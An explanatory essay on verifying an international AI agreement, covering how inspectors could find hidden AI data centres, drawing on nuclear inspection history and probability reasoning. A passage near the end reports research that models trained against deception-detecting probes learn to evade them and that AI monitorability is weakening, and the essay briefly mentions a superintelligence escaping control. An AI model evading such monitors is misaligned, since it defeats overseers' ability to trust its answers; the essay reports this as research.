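In 1998 the United States suspected secret nuclear work at a site in North Korea that it had no right to inspect. Newspapers reported that August that American intelligence agencies had found a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, in the country's north-west. Four years earlier, North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, some analysts judged from the amount of earth removed that the tunnels could hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and thought that nearby dams and a pipeline could supply its cooling water.

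North Korea first asked for $300 million to allow an inspection. After months of negotiation, it reached an agreement with the United States in March 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that Washington promised a project to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued to send food aid, which Washington described as purely humanitarian. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection.

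Fourteen Americans arrived on 18 May and spent most of the 20th to the 22nd at the site. They measured and filmed every underground area and crossed the complex several times by routes they chose. Nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The United States concluded that the site did not violate the 1994 agreement. American negotiators had expected that one visit might not remove every doubt and had secured the right to return, according to their spokesman, quoted by the Acronym Institute. A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later, according to the US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

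The visit took place about nine months after the newspaper reports. Workers could have carried machines out in that time, but the Americans found bare rock, and the result was still convincing because workers could hardly have removed every trace of floors, wiring and pipes. If the Americans had found finished halls with heavy power cables, the delay would have ruined the inspection, because machines might already have been removed. An AI verifier that found empty tunnels under a dam, large enough for a data centre, could likewise check whether they were bare rock or had been fitted out.

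The visits also could not rule out a secret nuclear programme elsewhere. Kumchang-ri was a false alarm, but North Korea did have such a programme. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, many kilometres away, that it had built without telling the IAEA.

### Twenty visits and two hundred buildings

Inspectors can't visit every suspicious building, so their success depends on how they choose. Suppose a search from outside leaves 200 candidate sites, as in the earlier example of false alarms, and the agreement allows 20 visits a year. If one of the 200 holds the secret project and the inspectors choose at random, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting it that year. If they choose a new random sample each year and the project doesn't move, they have a 41 percent chance of visiting it at least once in five years.

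Intelligence improves these odds. If analysts can rank the sites well enough that the true one has a 60 percent chance of being in the top 20, visiting those 20 gives inspectors the same chance of reaching it as visiting 120 sites at random. But if the host has a one in five chance of emptying or disguising the building in time, the chance that inspectors both reach the site and recognise it falls to 48 percent.

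A project with several sites is more exposed:

chance of visiting at least one hidden site ≈ 1 − (1 − share of candidates visited)^(number of hidden sites)

If ten of the 200 candidate buildings were hidden sites and inspectors visited 20 at random, without repeats, they would reach at least one hidden site 66 percent of the time. The table gives the figures for different numbers of random visits.

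| Hidden sites among 200 | 3 visits | 7 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 16% | 41% |
| 10 | 14% | 31% | 66% |

These figures assume that all ten sites are on the list of candidates. Small sites might not be, since many would be too ordinary to attract suspicion.

The verifier should probably still choose a few buildings at random, even though random visits find little. A state that learns how the analysts rank buildings can hide its project in one that ranks low. Random visits also protect sources, because the state can't tell whether inspectors chose a building by chance or because of an informer's tip. Replacing some chosen visits with random ones moderately lowers the chance of finding the project. If the top 15 sites included the true one half the time, 15 chosen visits and five random ones would have a 51 percent chance of finding it, compared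 with 60 percent for 20 chosen visits.

### Three or seven

The table also helps to explain the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear-test inspections a year. Washington had asked for 20 in 1960 and later came down to seven. Khrushchev offered three. He apparently believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that a few would be enough, though Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and felt humiliated when Washington asked for more.

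Suppose seismographs left 200 tremors a year that could have been either earthquakes or tests (the figure is invented). Inspectors choosing among them at random would have had a 1.5 percent chance of catching a single secret test with three visits and a 3.5 percent chance with seven, both too low to be of much use. For a series of ten tests, the chances of catching at least one would have been 14 and 31 percent, so the number of visits would have mattered more. With good intelligence about where to look, even three visits might have deterred cheating.

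Daley notes that the two governments also still disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Seven visits under tight restrictions could easily have been less useful than three with free movement. Likewise, a large quota of AI inspections would be of little use if the host had five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

### Access that exposes secrets

The main objection to short-notice inspections is that the access needed to check a state's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument about arms control in general in 2020, and they think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

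For example, in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq weeks earlier. Saddam Hussein had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made that complaint much harder to dismiss.

Daley applies the argument to AI and thinks the problem is self-reinforcing. Better analytical software lets a verifier detect more from the same records, but also infer more about unrelated matters. The host then has reason to release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. For instance, a photograph of a cooling system can help an analyst estimate how many chips a military laboratory has, and the position of the laboratory's power supply would be useful to a saboteur. Daley also suggests that a country with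 a large lead might see little benefit in monitoring, since it could hope to make the lead permanent.

Several measures can reduce the exposure. Managed access prevents inspectors from seeing model weights, code and documents. The inspectors can come from third countries, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires, though the United States and China might struggle to agree on which countries are neutral. A quota lets a government plan for a known limit. With 20 visits a year, it would expose at most 100 buildings in five years.

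History is also somewhat encouraging. British officials concluded from their own trial inspections that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepared carefully. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, though these were declared sites that each side could prepare for visitors. In one British exercise, however, the person playing the requesting state's observer had secret instructions to collect intelligence, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something.

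These protections are probably good enough for a commercial data centre or a factory. They are weaker for an intelligence agency's computer hall, whose very existence may be secret. A government that wanted to hide a training project might well choose such a place. The agreement therefore can't exempt military and intelligence sites, but it could give them stricter rules, such as a single inspector, no photographs, and only a yes or no answer on whether the building contains undeclared AI chips.

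### When the state says no

The workshop's participants thought that a violator expecting inspectors to find its chips would almost certainly refuse to let them in, because refusal would do it less political damage than exposure. But honest governments refuse too. From outside, North Korea's rejection of a special inspection in 1993, when it had almost certainly lied about its plutonium, looked much like its resistance to a visit to Kumchang-ri in 1998, when the tunnels were empty.

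When a host government refuses an inspection, inspectors can learn more from the alternatives it offers than from the refusal. A government protecting an unrelated secret can usually suggest another way to check the site, such as admitting one inspector, uncovering a few racks, or letting the team fit its own power meter outside. If it rejects every alternative, including ones that would expose very little, the innocent explanation becomes much less plausible. If the agreement makes refusal a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, that breach is easy to establish, but deciding whether the state is also hiding a secret project still requires a judgment about its motives.

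An agreement could also penalize refusals automatically, for example by counting any building that inspectors can't enter as full of AI chips. A site with a 14 MW power supply would then use up 10,000 H100-equivalents of the state's allowance. An honest government could accept that penalty for a few very secret buildings, but each further refusal would use up more of its allowance. The rule would also need a deadline for granting entry, because a state that delays inspectors for three days gains most of what it would get by refusing.

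## Weigh the evidence and reach a judgment

After a year or two of work, a verifier would have a chip count that roughly balances, many inspection reports, a few refused visits, and intelligence it can't fully share. This evidence probably wouldn't prove that a secret project exists, or that none does, but the verifier still has to tell its government how likely cheating is. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much each piece of evidence should change that estimate.

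### When the search finds nothing

The calculation uses the probability the verifier gave to a secret project before the search (say 20 percent), the probability that the search would detect such a project (80 percent), and the false-alarm rate, or the chance of an alarm about an honest state (5 percent). All three figures are invented.

Now imagine 1,000 states in this position. Of these, 200 are cheating and 800 are honest. The search raises an alarm about 160 of the cheats and misses 40. It also raises an alarm about 40 honest states and finds nothing in the other 760. So of the 800 states where it finds nothing, 40 are cheating, or 5 percent. Of the 200 that set off an alarm, 160 are cheating, or 80 percent. In general:

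suspicion after finding nothing = s(1 − d) ÷ [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

Here s is the initial suspicion, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Suspicion after finding nothing | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| Initial suspicion 5% | 1% | 46% |
| Initial suspicion 50% | 17% | 94% |
| Detection probability 50% | 12% | 71% |
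| Detection probability 95% | 1% | 83% |
| False-alarm rate 1% | 5% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate 20% | 6% | 50% |

The value of an empty search as evidence depends mostly on the detection probability and hardly at all on the false alarm rate, while the reverse is true of an alarm. Both also depend on the initial suspicion, about which people will disagree. An official who initially thinks a secret project is 50 percent likely and a colleague who thinks it is 5 percent likely could both accept the same empty report and still end up at 17 and 1 percent.

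The detection probability also has to apply to projects that a state would really attempt. A state that knows the verifier's methods will cheat only if it thinks it can evade them, so a search that finds 80 percent of test sites in an exercise might find far fewer real ones. The four hidden weapons programmes discussed earlier suggest a detection probability of about 46 percent over five years. If so, finding nothing after five years would lower a 20 percent suspicion only to about 12 percent.

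Bayes' rule also implies that if an alarm would raise suspicion, finding nothing must lower it. In the first example, the verifier has a 20 percent chance of ending at 80 percent suspicion and an 80 percent chance of ending at 5 percent, which averages out to the original 20 percent. Analysts commonly break this rule by taking an empty search as a sign of how well the state hides things.

### Three methods and one deception

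Suppose satellites, spies and inspectors each have a 50 percent chance of finding a secret project. If their failures are independent, all three miss it one time in eight, so together they have an 87.5 percent chance of finding it.

The three methods are unlikely to fail independently. If a state puts its chips in old tunnels on a military base, the tunnels hide them from satellites, the guards have an excuse to turn inspectors away, and the staff are already used to keeping secrets, so one choice of site weakens all three methods. If the methods always failed together, their combined chance of detection would be 50 percent, no better than one method alone.

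The three methods' failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the state has found a deception that defeats all three, and that otherwise they work independently. If each method detects a secret project half the time overall, it must succeed 71 percent of the time when there is no such deception. The overall chance that at least one method detects the project is then 68 percent. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, finding nothing would lower a 20 percent suspicion to 8 percent, compared with 3 percent if the methods were fully independent and 12 percent if they always failed together.

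A state can also rehearse its evasion. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring declared data centres, notes that a state could secretly test attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably. It could also test how well a site is hidden by photographing it with its own satellites and sending its own inspectors to look for it. The draft adds that the attacker would still have to get through every layer of defence at once, every time.

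One method can also make another's evidence easier to interpret. Satellite pictures of the Syrian reactor meant little to analysts until they had photographs from inside. A verifier would probably gain more from adding a method that fails for different reasons, such as checking the order books of a foreign memory maker, than from buying sharper satellite pictures. But more methods also bring more false alarms. If three independent methods each have a 5 percent false-alarm rate and any one of them can raise the alarm, an honest state has a 14 percent chance of setting one off. An alarm would then raise the verifier's suspicion from 20 percent to about 60 percent, instead of to 80 percent.

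### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to destroy them under supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the others and kept few records. It admitted this the next year, but inspectors could not confirm how much it had destroyed. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons, so the inspectors had good reason to distrust it.

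Iraq's accounts of its chemical weapons never balanced. In 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document indicating that the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs during the war with Iran, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors in 2003, told the Security Council that the agent was unaccounted for, but warned against assuming that it existed.

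American intelligence agencies did conclude, in an estimate of October 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In January 2003 President George W. Bush listed the missing materials and said that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. Blix's teams made more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

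A gap in the records is evidence of cheating only if a cheating state is more likely to have one than an honest state. A government that had destroyed weapons in a hurry and kept few records would have had gaps whether or not it was still hiding weapons. Suppose the chance of such gaps was 95 percent if Iraq had kept weapons and 90 percent if it hadn't. Someone who had put the chance that Iraq kept weapons at 20 percent should then have raised it to 21 percent after finding the gaps.

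Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was also weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it looked. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. American analysts mostly read the obstruction as concealment and gave little weight to inspections that found nothing. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were anxious not to be fooled again.

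A verifier counting AI chips would face similar gaps, since even an honest country will have lost track of some of its chips. To interpret a shortfall, the verifier needs to know how large an honest country's would be. It could find out by running a trial count in a country with no reason to hide anything, perhaps its own. *A system overview* cites Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, and recommends testing a monitoring system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces.

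### How much doubt to accept

Some critics of any agreement will demand near certainty. A search with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need a detection probability of 96 percent to lower a 20 percent suspicion to 1 percent, and 99.6 percent to lower it to 0.1 percent. Nothing in the record of secret weapons programmes suggests that a verifier could reach either figure. Samore (2018), in *North Korean verification*, likewise argued that any nuclear disarmament arrangement would probably leave some uncertainty, and that this might be acceptable.

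American governments have usually asked for less, a standard they call "effective verification". Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, gave the Senate the best-known definition in 1988: the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Violations too small to matter can go unnoticed under this standard. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect patterns of small violations. This would matter for AI because a state could build a large project out of many small sites.

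Verification can also succeed by persuading a state not to cheat. *A system overview* borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. According to the draft, the need for secrecy makes the defender's job much easier. An open enemy can attack as often as it likes, but a state that wants to stay in the agreement fails the first time it is caught, so random checks need to succeed only once.

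It is doubtful that a state caught cheating would face a serious penalty. If there is only an even chance that other governments would punish a violation, the probability of detection has to be twice as high as it would be if punishment were certain. If the worst penalty is the end of the agreement, a state caught cheating goes back to racing with a head start. The gain from cheating is also uncertain, and a government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any penalty. Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of its chance of being caught, so inspectors should make some of their successes public.

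Early detection seems the best standard to write into an AI agreement, because the parties can express it as a number of chips and a deadline. Deterrence could partly offset its weaknesses. A 46 percent chance of detection over five years is poor protection by itself, but it would deter a state that expected to lose, if caught, a little more than twice what it hoped to gain.

### The case against planning for the worst

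Governments may apply any of these standards far more strictly than they need to. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on nuclear experience to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for a government to set aside the worst possibilities. American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the equivalent fears are that a superintelligence will escape control and that a rival will cross an important threshold first. Uncertainty about what the rival can do then pushes governments into costly choices. Panda and McKeon also think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

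The "missile gap" shows how observation can help. In the late 1950s, American estimates allowed for well over a hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961, and the fear of falling behind helped justify a large American build-up. Satellite photographs, though imperfect, then brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25, and planners no longer had to rely on guesses.

The main reply is that AI may leave less room for error. If a country had secretly built 50 extra warheads during the Cold War, its rival could still have retaliated with thousands. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. He proposes a measure less demanding than a cap on AI, which would require each country to declare training runs above a certain size so that the other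 had warning.

The reply has some merit, but it applies to both options. A government that rejects an agreement because of a 5 percent chance of a secret project would then face a rival training openly, with all its chips. By the AI Futures Project's estimates for *Plan A*, the deal is about five times as likely to collapse or badly degrade by 2040 as a hidden project is to reach expert-level AI undetected. If those estimates are roughly right, excessive suspicion could do more harm than failing to detect a secret data centre.

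### After ten quiet years

Suspicion should fall over time, because a secret project has to avoid exposure every year. The table starts from a 20 percent suspicion and uses the exposure rate from the four weapons programmes, one for every eight years of secrecy. The middle column assumes that a project could have begun only at the start of the agreement. The last column adds an invented 2 percent chance each year that an honest state begins to cheat.

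| Years without exposure | Suspicion if cheating began at the start or never | Suspicion if cheating can begin later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 17% |
| 15 | 4% | 16% |

Even a small chance that a state will start cheating removes most of the reassurance from having found nothing so far. A verifier therefore can't become less vigilant after a few years without a detected violation, which is when governments are likely to cut its budget.

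Hidden chips also wear out. If between 5 and 10 percent fail each year and the state can't replace them, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to between 170,000 and 300,000 in ten years. But better algorithms would probably more than make up for the loss. Even if the agreement slowed progress so much that the computation needed for a given model halved only every four years, that computation would fall almost sixfold in ten years. The surviving chips could then do between two and three and a half times as much as the whole stock could at the start. New chip factories would add to the problem if inspectors didn't reach them before they shipped their first products.

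A verifier should report that a hidden project becomes less likely over the years, but that any project that survives becomes more dangerous. *Introducing Plan A* expects that a dangerous AI might one day need only the kind of computer a university owns, and that after this point no agreement between rivals who distrust each other could work. It recommends achieving the agreement's goals within a decade or two. It also notes that such deals can be short-lived. The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026.

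### Lie detectors and AI auditors

*Plan A* relies on two new technologies, better lie detectors and AI auditors, to establish by 2040 whether a state has a secret AI training project. The auditors would examine a country's secrets without revealing them. The AI Futures Project calls both possible "AI Silver Bullet" technologies and wants researchers to speed up their development.

Lie detectors would have to be extremely accurate to reveal a secret project. Suppose a verifier questions 1,000 officials, 20 of whom know about one. A device that is right 90 percent of the time would flag about 18 of the 20, but also about 98 of the 980 truthful officials. The total would be about 116, compared with about 100 in an honest state, and chance might explain the difference. If the device were right 99 percent of the time, it would flag about 30 people, compared with about 10 in an honest state, which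 would be much harder to dismiss. Questioning only the people certain to know, such as the head of state, would require fewer tests. But a head of state would have to agree to be tested with a rival's machine, and could arrange not to know the details.

Current evidence, including the doubts about polygraphs, is discouraging. Aftergood (2021) describes a 2008 report to the US Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, on whether sensors or observers could recognise malicious intent from people's bodies and behaviour. JASON found the problem far from solved and thought that cultural differences might be insurmountable without years of training. The report is old and dealt with spotting hidden enemies rather than questioning officials, but nobody seems to have shown that a device can do the harder job *Plan A* requires.

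AI auditors look more promising. Lawfare explains that cryptographic methods let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. Two governments might agree on an AI model and a list of questions. The inspected state would load its budgets, payrolls and electricity records into a sealed computer, where the model would read all of them and output only its answers to those questions. No team of human inspectors could read that many records, and no government would give them access.

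*A system overview* describes how part of this could work in declared data centres. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic and give the verifier only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the data from a hash, but any change to the data would change the hash. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random, and the state would have to supply the matching data for checking in a sealed room. Neither side would trust chips made by the other, so each side's machines would repeat the calculation and compare results. The draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The plan in *Verification for International AI Governance* also relies on special-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility for private computation.

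None of this would reveal a data centre that the state had left out of its declaration. An auditor can prove that it read the records correctly, but not that the state supplied all of them. Requiring the state to submit hashes of its customs files and grid readings every month might help a little, because it would have to decide on any forgeries before it knew what the auditor would ask. It would then have to keep years of forged records consistent with the rest, and an AI auditor might be good at noticing where they didn't agree.

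Both governments would also have to trust the auditor. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *Avoiding AI Deception* that simple tools that read a model's internal activity can catch 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers, but that training a model against such a tool can teach it to evade detection. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

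As David (in Somerville) points out, better tools would let countries restart data centres that an early treaty would have to shut, so they are worth building even if they never settle the question of hidden sites. Good auditors could well exist by 2040, since fourteen years is a long time in AI. But a government negotiating now should assume that some doubt about hidden sites will remain for the whole life of the agreement.

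### When the answer is still unclear

A verifier that can't reach a firm conclusion can still ask, inspect or publish, and its government can impose sanctions, suspend the agreement or leave it. How sure they need to be depends on what a mistake would cost:

suspicion needed to act = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Privately questioning an honest state might do a hundredth as much damage as ignoring a real project, so a suspicion of 1 percent would justify asking. If leaving the agreement by mistake would be as harmful as ignoring a real project, a government should be more than 50 percent sure that the project exists before it leaves. Someone who thinks ignoring a project would be nine times as harmful as leaving by mistake would leave at 10 percent, so the argument about worst cases affects how sure a government needs to be.

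The natural first step is to ask the suspected state for an explanation. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had a standing commission where they could raise suspicions privately, but it didn't always work. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 that seemed to break the treaty on missile defences, and Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. Asking also warns a guilty state, so a verifier that suspects a small, movable site should inspect it before asking about it.

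Baker found one accusation of serious secret cheating under the inspected missile treaties, and it went through most of the later steps. The United States questioned Russia privately about a new cruise missile in 2013 and published the accusation in 2014. It put trade restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017, then suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it that August. Russia denied the violation throughout and kept the missile. The process took six years, whereas a large hidden site could finish a forbidden training run in weeks. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

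Publishing evidence can bring in other governments, but it may expose a source and make it harder for either side to back down. Sanctions would have to come from individual countries, because the United States and China can each veto UN Security Council measures. The United States could cut off chipmaking equipment, and China could restrict rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025. Both could do so without any agreement, and each has already used such measures in other disputes, so the threat may deter less than it should.

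Suspension can be partial. A government that suspected its rival of hiding 100,000 chips might raise its own limit by the same number until inspectors settled the matter. This would cancel much of the cheat's advantage while inspections continued. But it would be a bad remedy if the agreement existed because both sides thought larger training runs were too dangerous for anyone.

*Plan A* also includes a more drastic threat, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, knowing that it would lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan offers almost no options between an argument by telephone between two presidents and the destruction of a large part of both economies. In a nuclear crisis, radar can show whether missiles are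 on their way, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present.

*A system overview* proposes part of a better design, in which the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps that each require the suspected state to disclose more. The steps must end in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Without this procedure, a cheating state could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, or a nervous verifier could treat every malfunction as a violation. Such steps are easier to arrange for a faulty sensor than for a rumour about a tunnel, where the state may have nothing more to disclose.

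Withdrawal is the hardest step to reverse, and it usually ends inspections too. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 because it wanted stricter terms, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond those limits and removed the agency's cameras. The United States then knew less about Iran's programme than it had under the agreement.
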